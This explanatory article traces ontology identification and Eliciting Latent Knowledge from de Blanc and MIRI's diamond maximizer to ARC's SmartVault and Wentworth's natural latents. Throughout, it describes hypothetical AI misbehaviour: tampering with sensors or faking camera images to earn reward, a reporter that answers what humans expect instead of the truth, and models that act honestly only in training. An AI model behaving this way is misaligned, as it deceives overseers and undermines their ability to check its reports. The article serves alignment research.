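# Ontology identification and Eliciting Latent Knowledge: matching an AI's concepts to human concepts

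## An agent's goal when its picture of the world changes, 2011 to 2016

Ontology identification is the problem of finding what in an AI's model of the world corresponds to the concepts humans use to state goals and questions. It arises both when people try to give an AI a goal and when they try to ask it what is true. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) named the second version Eliciting Latent Knowledge in 2021.

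An ontology here is the set of things and states an agent uses to model the world, such as squares on a board, atoms, or people. A utility function gives each state a number for how desirable it is, and the agent picks the actions with the highest expected utility.

Much of any useful model consists of latent variables, which the agent infers from observations and never observes directly. For example, a doctor infers a fever from a thermometer reading, and an infection from the fever. A Bayes net represents such a model as variables connected by arrows (infection to fever, fever to reading) and gives the probabilities of each variable based on the variables that point to it. People's goals are mostly about latent variables. The doctor wants the infection gone, and a low reading is only evidence that it is.

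Now suppose a machine predicts the readings better than the doctor can, from several thousand chemical concentrations, none of which is "infection". The goal "no infection" can't be evaluated in that model until someone works out which patterns of concentrations count as an infection. An agent that switches from the doctor's model to the machine's faces an ontological crisis, meaning that its old goal is undefined in its new ontology.

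### De Blanc's map between two models

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considered an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may contain no atoms, and it is no longer obvious how to score a state of the world against its goal.

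One way to avoid this problem is to define utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same however the agent explains them. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximizes the values it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc rejected this option because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want in the world, and the agent may seek to manipulate it. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gave the example of an agent that earns reward whenever its video feed shows smiling faces. If capable enough, it would probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Soares also cited a real case from 2002, in which an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillator instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up oscillations from nearby computers.

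De Blanc kept the goal in terms of the world and looked for a systematic way to translate it from the agent's old model to its new one. He worked with finite state models, which have a finite number n of hidden states. At each step, such a model takes an action as input, moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and outputs a sensor reading with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Two kinds of matrix describe the model completely. Each action x has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ, whose column j lists the probability of each next state when the current state is j. The output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading (rows) in each state (columns). The actions and readings belong to the agent's body, so they stay fixed when the model changes.

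The utility function U covers only the states of the old model, O₀. De Blanc proposed building a map φ from the new model, O₁, to O₀ and using the composite U∘φ as the new utility function. The map is stochastic, assigning each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

Everything depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc wanted it to follow from the structure of the two models, whatever labels their states carry, and to come close to an exact one-to-one match when the models themselves nearly match. He therefore added a second map in the opposite direction, which he wrote φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and required that each model be able to simulate the other through the pair. Take a state in the new model, translate it with φ, let the old model predict the result of an action,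 and translate that result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. Predictions of sensor readings should agree too. In symbols, φ and φ⁻¹ minimize

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution p and an approximation q it is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all outcomes. It is zero when the two agree and grows as q gives less probability to things that p makes likely. If q gives no probability to something that p allows, it is infinite. For matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences column by column. (His printed formula has φ⁻¹A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in the output terms, where the dimensions do not fit. His prose compares A₀φ with A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ with A₀, as here.)

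He tried the method on a corridor. The agent starts with a model of four squares in a row. It can step left or right, a step into an end wall leaves it where it was, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for φ by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps changes that improve the score. The search found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave this matrix:

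| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal is U = (0, 0, 0, 1). Composing it with φ gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

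The example is an easy case for the method, though. The agent has a sensor reading for "right end", and exactly one square in each model produces it, so the output terms alone nearly determine the match. The method works less well for a goal in the interior of the corridor. De Blanc did not work out such a case, but it can be calculated from his matrix. If the goal is the second square from the left, U = (0, 1, 0, 0), the translated utility function is (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). Square 2 in the new model keeps its full value, but the middle square gets about half, even though it is third from the left. The agent would be roughly indifferent between being in the middle square for certain and a coin toss between square 2 and a square with no value.

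That half comes from the need to predict well. A step left from the new middle square leads to new square 2. Through the translation, the agent is in old square 2 or old square 3 with about equal probability, the step takes it to old square 1 or old square 2, and φ⁻¹ then gives new square 2 a probability of about 0.35. This is a poor forecast, but matching the middle square with old square 2 alone would give a worse one. The translated forecast would then put the agent at the left end and give new square 2 almost no probability, which would make the divergence very large. Matching the middle square with old square 3 alone fails in the same way for a step right. φ therefore splits the middle square between the two old squares, and the split carries over into the utility function, although nothing in the criterion concerns the goal's purpose.

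De Blanc also wrote that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This holds for the four old squares, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. But the new middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276, which is lower than its probability of landing on either neighbor.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it applies only to a certain class of ontologies and becomes intractable for large ones. He left open how to handle new sensors, time steps of different lengths, continuous models and large structured ontologies. In a forum thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought the search for specific algorithms "highly premature" because so many hard philosophical problems had to be solved first. Another asked why he had chosen the Kullback-Leibler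 divergence, which is not symmetric. The asymmetry is defensible because each term compares a model's own matrix with an approximation to it, and the sum includes both directions of translation. But de Blanc gave no argument for this measure over others, and ARC also criticized the method a decade later.

### The diamond maximizer

De Blanc's employer, the Singularity Institute, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and added the problem to its research agenda. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked the general question of how to find a given goal's ontology inside a given model of the world, and which kinds of model allow this.

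MIRI's researchers set aside the complexity of human values by using a goal that looks easy to define. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a program that, given vast computing power, would create as much diamond as physically possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If nobody can write even this program, the complexity of human values cannot be the only obstacle.

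*Ontology identification problem*, on Arbital, a website that hosted much of MIRI's expository writing, distinguishes two ways a hand-written diamond goal can fail. The first is an unknown substrate, where the programmers do not know what diamond ultimately consists of. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but there may be something beneath quarks. The second is an unknown representation, where they know what diamond is but cannot find it in the agent's model. A companion tutorial, LessWrong's *ontology identification*, describes programmers who show the AI graphite and diamond through its webcam and note which parts of the model respond. When the AI later reorganizes its model to save computation, they have to start again.

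The problem of unknown representations is most severe in AIXI. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that take its actions as input and output predictions of its sensory inputs and rewards. Shorter programs start with higher probability, and AIXI updates these probabilities on evidence. The programmers know what a program's output means, because it has to match the bits coming from the webcam, but they know nothing about what happens inside the program. A program that predicts well presumably contains some representation of the environment, but this could be in any format, so no general rule can turn the contents of a program's working memory into a count of diamonds. Arbital's extreme example is a program that simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, and gives that civilization a motive to predict AIXI's inputs. To count the diamonds around AIXI,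 the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilization and read the number from its thoughts, which would work only if the civilization had already calculated it.

An obvious fix is to allow only hypotheses in a format the programmers chose. Suppose they know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, as in about 1900. They build a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Each carbon atom is a type-6 object with a list of the atoms it has bonded with, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. Arbital's example assumes that the simulated physics fits everything the programmers have observed so far and that the agent knows how to turn simulated light on its webcam into predicted data.

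Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe directly. The simplest one that still fits the data is probably a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent comes to believe in this computer and tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside the computer, though it is unclear what it would actually do.

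Adding quantum universes to the agent's hypotheses does not help if the utility function stays the same. The function identifies no type-6 objects in a quantum universe, so it returns zero there whatever the agent does. Because every action gets the same score in these universes, they do not affect what the agent chooses. The agent would become nearly certain that it lives in a quantum universe, but would still choose its actions based only on the tiny chance that it does not.

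There may never be another such surprise in physics. Arbital argues that the unknown representation will probably cause trouble first anyway, because an AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it finds new physics.

### Rebinding the goal, and what it decides

A sensible agent that learned about nuclei would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and would keep making diamond. Arbital calls the task of producing this behavior utility rebinding, which means redefining the terms of a goal so that it applies to a new model of the world. According to the entry, nobody had a candidate formula. De Blanc's φ produces a translated goal, but only for small finite models, and Soares counted it as a "preliminary examination" of a problem that remained open.

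Part of the difficulty is that a new ontology brings distinctions that the old goal didn't cover. An agent that knows about neutrons can ask whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, counts as carbon. Yudkowsky could settle this in advance by allowing any number of neutrons, but a programmer in 1900, who didn't know that neutrons exist, could not have. The tutorial compares this seemingly trivial question about diamonds to one about human values: whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who has valued whole human minds, and then learns that minds consist of parts, has to decide how much to value a creature with some of the parts. That decision doesn't follow from the facts about chimpanzee brains, and anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions makes it implicitly. A similar decision was implicit in de Blanc's corridor, where the middle square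 got its half from a calculation about prediction.

A philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argued that "ontology identification" covers many problems of unequal difficulty. Some concern the level of detail, ranging from simple reductions to ontologies with no common measure. Others concern the physical or social context in which a goal makes sense. On this view, there may be no single formula for rebinding.

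One starting point MIRI suggested was a transparent prior, which would limit the agent's hypotheses to a language that the utility function can take as input. Dynamic Bayes nets, which repeat a Bayes net over successive time steps, are one candidate. They are very general, and they at least allow a goal to refer to "the cause of" an observation. The hope is that the best hypothesis in such a language would already contain diamond as a category. But the best net might simulate some other program, and the search for diamond would then face the same opacity as before.

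If the model is readable, programmers could search it for things made of six each of three kinds of part, with each thing bound to four others of the same kind. They could repeat the search whenever the model changed. This works as long as they can guess how the model would represent carbon.

The agent's designers could also show it labeled pictures and define diamond as whatever causes the pictures labeled "diamond". But a picture has many causes, including the light, the stone, the geological pressure that formed the stone and the laws of physics. It is an open question which set of labels would single out the stone. Arbital also raises a problem that it credits to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded ARC. A distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of the agent, and an agent clever enough to foresee this might conclude that the simulator is the most probable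 cause of its sensory data.

An agent that is unsure could ask its programmers, but it needs a concept of "programmer" to do so, and the same change in its picture of the world can break that concept. For example, an agent told that programmers are made of carbon atoms may find only quantum fields in its new picture. The LessWrong tutorial treats the problem as critical because a botched ontology identification could disable the mechanism for correcting mistakes.

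### Is the difficulty an artifact of hand-coding?

The sharpest criticism appeared in the comments under the Arbital entry, where one commenter argued that in every serious proposal for giving an AI human values, the AI learns what people mean from what it perceives, and programmers don't write the goal by hand in its ontology. Whatever process first taught the AI what a programmer is could teach it again after its model of physics changes. More likely, the commenter thought, the AI's beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would change along with its beliefs about physics, with no separate step to rebind the word. The commenter also objected that because diamond is so easy to define, the example tempts people to specify a world and point at the carbon, a strategy everyone already regards as unworkable. Six months and several discussions later, the commenter still held this view and reported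 that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached it independently. The commenter added that people at MIRI, when pressed, gave a subtler justification that nobody had published in full.

The criticism is right about hand-coding, and MIRI's side hardly disputes this, since the tutorial concludes that programmers should avoid hand-coded utility functions. The criticism also somewhat weakens the story of the giant atomic computer, which assumes an agent that can never give up the physics its programmers gave it.

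Soares gives the best answer to the rest. His version of the problem is about evaluation and does not depend on how the agent got its goal. To judge how well any agent achieves a goal, one has to look at what happened in the world as well as at what the agent observed. That requires searching a model of the world, which may use unfamiliar physics, for the imprecise concepts people use to state their goals. Learning from perceptions does not remove this step. An agent that has learned "diamond" from its camera has tied the word to something in its model. If that something is the appearance of diamond, the agent has the same reason to put a fake in front of its camera as the agent with the photograph of smiling faces.

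The commenter accepted that there is "some real problem" in getting agents to care about things in the real world, but objected to using diamonds to work on it. The two sides therefore disagree about whether ordinary learning will tie a word to the right thing. Labeled pictures alone cannot settle this, because "diamond" and "whatever leads people to label a picture diamond" fit every correctly labeled example equally well.

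## Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2021: training a model to answer in human concepts

ARC approached the problem through machine learning. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) started with a model that already predicts the world well, using whatever concepts its training produced. They asked how to train it to answer people's questions about what it has inferred.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the SmartVault as its running example, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI's central component is the predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show. People rate the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate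 their ratings, and the system uses that model to search for actions whose forecasts get high ratings.

That search may find actions that swap the diamond for a fake or put a false image in front of the camera, much like Soares's photograph of smiling faces. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues preferred to ask the predictor questions rather than depend on an arms race between the owner and the security system. If the predictor forecasts a picture of a diamond because someone will have tampered with the camera, its calculations must reflect the tampering somewhere. So they added a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. ELK is the problem of training the reporter to give the answers implied by that computation, even when nobody can check them.

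### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault so that people can follow everything that happens and answer questions about it with confidence. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering correctly when events become too complicated for people to follow. ARC found this plausible but described how it could fail.

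Suppose the predictor and people both work by inference in Bayes nets, but in different ones. The human net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net instead has a variable for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position.

A direct translator searches the position variables for the diamond, checks which of the human options covers those coordinates, and gives that option as its answer. A human simulator ignores the position variables. It takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them. Three cases show the difference:

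| Case | Where the predictor's variables put the diamond | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night (training) | On the pedestal | Diamond on the pedestal | Inside the SmartVault | Inside the SmartVault |
| Clumsy theft (training) | In the thief's pack | Thief taking the diamond | Inside a robber's pack | Inside a robber's pack |
| Theft behind a faked image | In the thief's pack | Diamond on the pedestal | Inside a robber's pack | Inside the SmartVault |

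Both reporters get a perfect score in training. They give different answers only when the video contains no clue that a person could notice, so nobody can label those cases correctly. If the training labels have mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

This doesn't show that training would produce the human simulator. Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numbers step by step to reduce its errors, and nobody knows which of two equally accurate reporters it would find. ARC counted the possibility as a failure because it wanted a method that works in the worst case, however the predictor works. Its researchers played a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the strategy fails. The breaker has to show a model giving a clearly false answer to a straightforward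 question when it "knows" better. One such case is enough to reject a strategy, even if the case is improbable. The researchers were this strict because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with no time left to find another.

### From better labels to ontology mismatch

People label only what they can see, so training doesn't rule out the human simulator. The builder next proposes giving the labeler more information. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then reports what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer happens to check numbers 12, 90 and 17 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training.

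But a reporter could instead make the best possible inference within the human Bayes net, checking for all hundred weaknesses. In training, this reporter would miss an attack only when the predictor missed it too, so the direct translator would have no advantage over it. The reporter would still fail against an attack that relies on something outside the human net. ARC's example is a fact about transistors that lets someone corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocent to people.

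The builder can respond by extending what people understand, using AI assistants to help them do science faster so that the operator's labels reflect the new knowledge. Christiano and colleagues granted, for the sake of argument, that such assistants would be honest and competent. But gradient descent may produce some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than any process of explanation would need. Training a successor to AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, could take far less computation than training a model that explains why each protein folds as it does. ARC wanted a solution that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without safeguards. Within that limit, the predictor may end up with knowledge that the assistants can't pass on, and a reporter confined to what people have learned would miss any tampering that relied on it.

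People could then skip the explanations and adopt the best available model directly. A speculative method called imitative generalization searches possible changes to the human Bayes net for the one that lets people, with AI help, predict best. Ideally, the change would add variables for transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the best net has no variables for diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the video very well but could not label anything except the video. ARC called this ontology mismatch.

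Each round of the argument improves the labels, but the last round ends with the same problem MIRI had with the diamond maximizer, a model that predicts well and no way to find the diamond in it. Christiano and colleagues thought that people who studied such a net for long enough might recognize the true correspondence between its concepts and human ones. They wanted an explanation of how to recognize it in any net, however, and didn't have one.

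ARC used "ontology identification" for a special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. ELK also covers predictors that work differently, such as ones that have learned to run their own learning or planning processes. ARC was very uncertain whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

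ARC mainly worried that the mismatch would be messy, with parts of the predictor's computation matching no human concept. It did not expect a mismatch like the one between Newtonian physics and string theory. ARC's example was the large language models of the time, whose internals contained some structures researchers could recognize and many they couldn't.

### Penalizing the human simulator

If labels can't separate the two reporters, adding a penalty for complexity to the training score might. A direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, including every relationship among their concepts. So one could expect the penalty to favor the translator.

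The catch is that the length of the human simulator depends only on the human model, which stays the same size, while the translator may have to grow with the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 10 million parameters and that the translator needs one parameter for every 100 variables in the predictor:

| Variables in the predictor | Length of the direct translator | Length of the human simulator | Reporter the penalty favors |
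|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 10 million | Direct translator |
| 1 billion | 10 million | 10 million | Neither |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 10 million | Human simulator |

This steady growth is an assumption. ARC claimed only that the translator's length has no obvious upper limit. In its example, a predictor describes a room in terms of rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, and each change lengthens the translation needed to answer how many people are in the room. ARC admitted that this can't go on forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. Despite the counterexample, then, the penalty may work for predictors up to a certain size, but nobody knows what that size is. ARC also guessed that the penalty might fail later for a real, messy network than for an ideal Bayes net, because much of the network would not belong to a single unified model.

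A penalty on computation time can give the translator an advantage, because it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to start again in the human net. The penalty fails if inference in the human net is easy enough on the training questions, because the simulator's running time is then fixed too and the same crossover occurs. ARC did not consider this settled, and thought a well-chosen set of hard questions might still give the translator a lasting advantage.

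Another option is to penalize inconsistency between answers about different situations. Suppose a harmless-looking action makes tampering likely, so that after it the diamond looks safe half the time, almost always because of tampering. A human simulator's answers don't reflect this link, so it reports a 25% chance of tampering and a 25% chance that the vault really stopped the thief, and almost never both at once. A person who looked across many cases could notice this odd pattern. But a reporter could also learn to add false correlations that hide it, and ARC suspected that such a trick always exists and might take little computation.

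Two further penalties failed, though their counterexamples are less direct. The first penalizes reporters for reading variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor computes the video last, so a reporter that needs the video may be simulating a human. But if a thief first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if no one can notice, a bad reporter can answer "safe" as soon as it is clear what people will believe, before the predictor has computed whether the theft takes place. The second penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors, as the human simulator does because it reads only the video and the actions. A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it is not.

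Christiano and colleagues ended more hopeful than they started. Several of the penalties seemed to handle the simplest form of the human simulator, and the researchers were no longer sure that a fundamental obstacle existed.

### How ARC's problem differs from MIRI's

ARC credited MIRI with working on ontology identification long before, and said it used the term in roughly the same sense as MIRI. It also regarded the pointers problem, which John Wentworth posed in 2020, as essentially equivalent. It listed three differences from the older work.

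ARC asked only for correct answers in clear-cut cases, such as when a thief has plainly taken the diamond, while MIRI's writers dwelt on borderline cases such as carbon-14 and chimpanzees. ARC argued that such answers might be enough even when the AI is very capable, because people could use them to choose futures in which humans stay safe and keep their options open, and leave the harder questions to later generations. This postpones the decisions that made utility rebinding so difficult.

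ARC also assumed a single model trained by gradient descent, whereas de Blanc and Arbital had imagined an agent whose picture of the world changes while it pursues a goal. ARC considered this difference mostly a matter of framing. It was also less inclined to assume that the inside of a trained network resembles a world model at all, so it preferred to work on ELK as a whole.

ARC objects that de Blanc's two-way simulation method, a form of bisimulation, can mistranslate states in which someone has tampered with the sensors. If the real state is X but the tampering makes people seem to see state Y, the method does best by translating X as Y, because this exactly reproduces what people expect to observe.

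De Blanc's formula confirms this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the human model the pedestal looks occupied 99% of the time when the diamond is there and 1% of the time when it is gone. In the AI's model, the pedestal always looks occupied when a perfect fake hides a theft. Translating this state as "there" gives a penalty of log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, in the term that compares sensor readings. Translating it correctly as "gone" gives a penalty of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. The criterion that found the right end of the corridor thus produces a human simulator when the sensors can be fooled. ARC added that this would probably not surprise de Blanc, who never claimed to have a worst-case solution.

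### Two attempts to show that ELK is impossible

One response to ARC's request for feedback argued that a solution would be suspiciously powerful. Suppose a method always finds a reporter that never says "yes" when the truth is "no", and that correctly says "yes" in at least one case beyond those that people can label. One could add the new cases to the training data and repeat. If a good enough predictor is always available, the process can stop only when the reporter answers every case correctly. But how a concept applies to strange cases depends on what people value. People don't mind if a diamond is turned into its mirror image, but a mirror-image dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. The training data contained only plain facts, so it's unclear where the reporter's knowledge of human values would have come from. Several readers replied that the argument moves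 from questions with objective answers to questions without them. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" to the latter, and a planner could keep to futures in which the diamond is unambiguously safe. The argument's proponents answered that knowing when to stop also requires knowledge of values, but they conceded that they had no formal impossibility result and hadn't shown that the process converges. The readers' replies seem right for ARC's narrow version of the problem.

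*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) gives a formal result using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and the utility it receives. One diagram describes the real environment, and another describes what the agent believes about it. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in question. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable, given what the agent observes. The developers can base their feedback only on variables they observe.

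The proofs assume that the two diagrams contain the same variables, that each question names one of them unambiguously, and that the agent is never wrong about its direct observations. These assumptions rule out ontology mismatch. Friedl and colleagues also limited themselves to "robustly capable" agents, whose behavior is optimal for their goal under every change of circumstances considered.

One encouraging result is that honest and truthful behavior coincide when the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough, because its best guess will then be correct. This holds for almost all environments in which the agent's decision affects only its own reward. More generally, an agent that wants a reward for true answers does best by saying what it thinks most likely, even if it is sometimes wrong. For example, if a football referee relies on assistants who are right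 99% of the time, and a perfect video review later rewards each correct call, the referee should report honestly. Correct feedback is therefore enough if the evaluator is right everywhere, including in cases the agent hasn't met in training.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an "evaluation simulator", the general version of ARC's human simulator. The main theorem is that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator.

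The proof compares two goals. One rewards the agent for giving the most probable value of the variable, and the other for matching the evaluator's verdict. The evaluator is right throughout training, so the same behavior is optimal for both goals. An agent that always tries to match the evaluator's verdict is therefore optimal in training, and an indifferent strategy cannot rule it out. Outside training, this agent gives the wrong answer in some case that the evaluator gets wrong.

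The word "impossibility" overstates the result. The theorem shows that such a strategy can't guarantee an honest agent, but not how likely a dishonest one is. It depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference, which the paper defines in terms of what the developers know. If gradient descent in fact always found the honest agent, but nobody could show it, the strategy would still count as indifferent. The theorem formalizes ARC's 2021 observation that the two reporters have the same score. It doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model, including ARC's penalties, provided someone can show that they exclude the simulator.

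Even if the AI's model shared variables with the human's, including one that meant exactly "where is the diamond", training on human feedback would not guarantee that the AI reports that variable's value. Finding the right concept in the model is therefore a separate task from getting the model to answer with it.

### Forecasts, prizes and ARC's work in 2026

In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50%. He gave a 25% chance that major progress within a year would qualitatively change the situation.

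The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also asked the public for ideas. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it offered $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal and noted that it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of so far. The first round brought 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. By the end of the contest in early 2022, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

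The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then moved toward explaining why a network behaves as it does. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's behavior better than one can by running it on random inputs. What ARC calls a mechanistic estimate is calculated from the network's weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. This matters for ELK because a human simulator passes every test that people can check and fails on the others. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates that clearly beat sampling for simple, wide networks with random weights. These networks were untrained, and ARC described itself as "a long way" from training frontier models with these methods.

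Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the program closest to the SmartVault, has stalled. It is meant to flag cases in which a model's output looks good for the wrong reason, such as a picture of a diamond that comes from a tampered camera. In June 2026, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody had managed to turn this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it was "mostly on the back burner".

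Christiano had left ARC but returned in 2026 to lead it. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train against those predictions. He hopes to predict failures such as a model telling the truth only when it believes it is in training. The plan depends on explanations being not much harder to find than the behavior they explain, which he considered less likely than not. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His 50% estimate from 2021 was for a different question, whether a solution exists at all. If the new approach fails, he thought there was a significant chance that ARC would know within six to twelve months.

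## Wentworth's natural abstractions, from a question in 2020 to a theorem in 2025

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), alignment researcher John Wentworth asked what, if anything, the latent variables in a person's model correspond to in the world or in another model. ARC later asked how to train an AI to answer in human concepts, but Wentworth first wanted to know what would make such an answer correct.

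He imagined an AI that learns what someone wants by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world a genocide is under way in a remote country, but none of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. When a picture does show mass graves, usually in a news broadcast, the person ranks that world low. The AI concludes that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. It has learned the person's estimate of how good each world is, but the person cares about how good it really is. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead is also a problem, because people can't foresee all the consequences and have no concept of some actions, as a premodern thinker had none of genetic engineering.

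Wentworth modeled the person as an agent whose utility function takes as input latent variables such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, even if they will never find out. But a latent variable is defined only within a model, and the model can be wrong. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, and not just to believe that they are, even though ghosts don't exist.

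This creates a dilemma for a helpful AI. If it adopts the person's model, it inherits the model's mistakes and predicts badly. If it uses a better model, that model may not contain the things the person's utility function takes as input. Observing the person's behavior won't resolve this, because their choices depend on their estimates and reveal nothing about how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect.

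### Why trees differ from ghosts

Wentworth thought that at least some latent variables correspond to something in the world. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. An alien or an AI with a very different model could notice the same pattern because the pattern is useful for prediction.

The natural abstraction hypothesis generalizes this to most of the high-level concepts people use. It holds that the physical world can be summarized well, because little of the detail in one place matters far away, and that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same summaries. Wentworth's slide presentation *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* adds that something like the first claim must often be true for science to work. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) proposed looking for evidence by building an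 "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in an environment and represent them in a standard format.

In a rotating gear, for example, anyone can estimate the speed of rotation from the average motion of the atoms in any small patch, given the patch's distance from the axis, but the thermal jiggling of a single atom leaves no usable trace elsewhere. Wentworth's early mathematics described what survives as information passes along a chain of variables, as in the children's game of telephone. The amount of information about the starting point can't rise or drop below zero, so it levels off. From then on, each link passes on what remains with almost no loss.

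### Alice, Bob and the temperature of a gas

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, have probabilistic models of the same environment that assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the dependence between the observables with a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. Alice wants a guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whichever latent variable Bob uses.

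The answer rests on two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, seeing X₁ adds nothing to what they know about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** either observable is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled to equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact states of two well-separated chunks, each with a great many molecules. Either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so redundancy holds approximately. Molecular chaos scrambles everything else, so for someone who knows the temperature, one chunk reveals almost nothing more about the other. Other variables meet only one of the conditions:

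| Latent variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the temperature is above 20°C | No, the chunks still share the exact temperature | Yes, except very close to 20°C |
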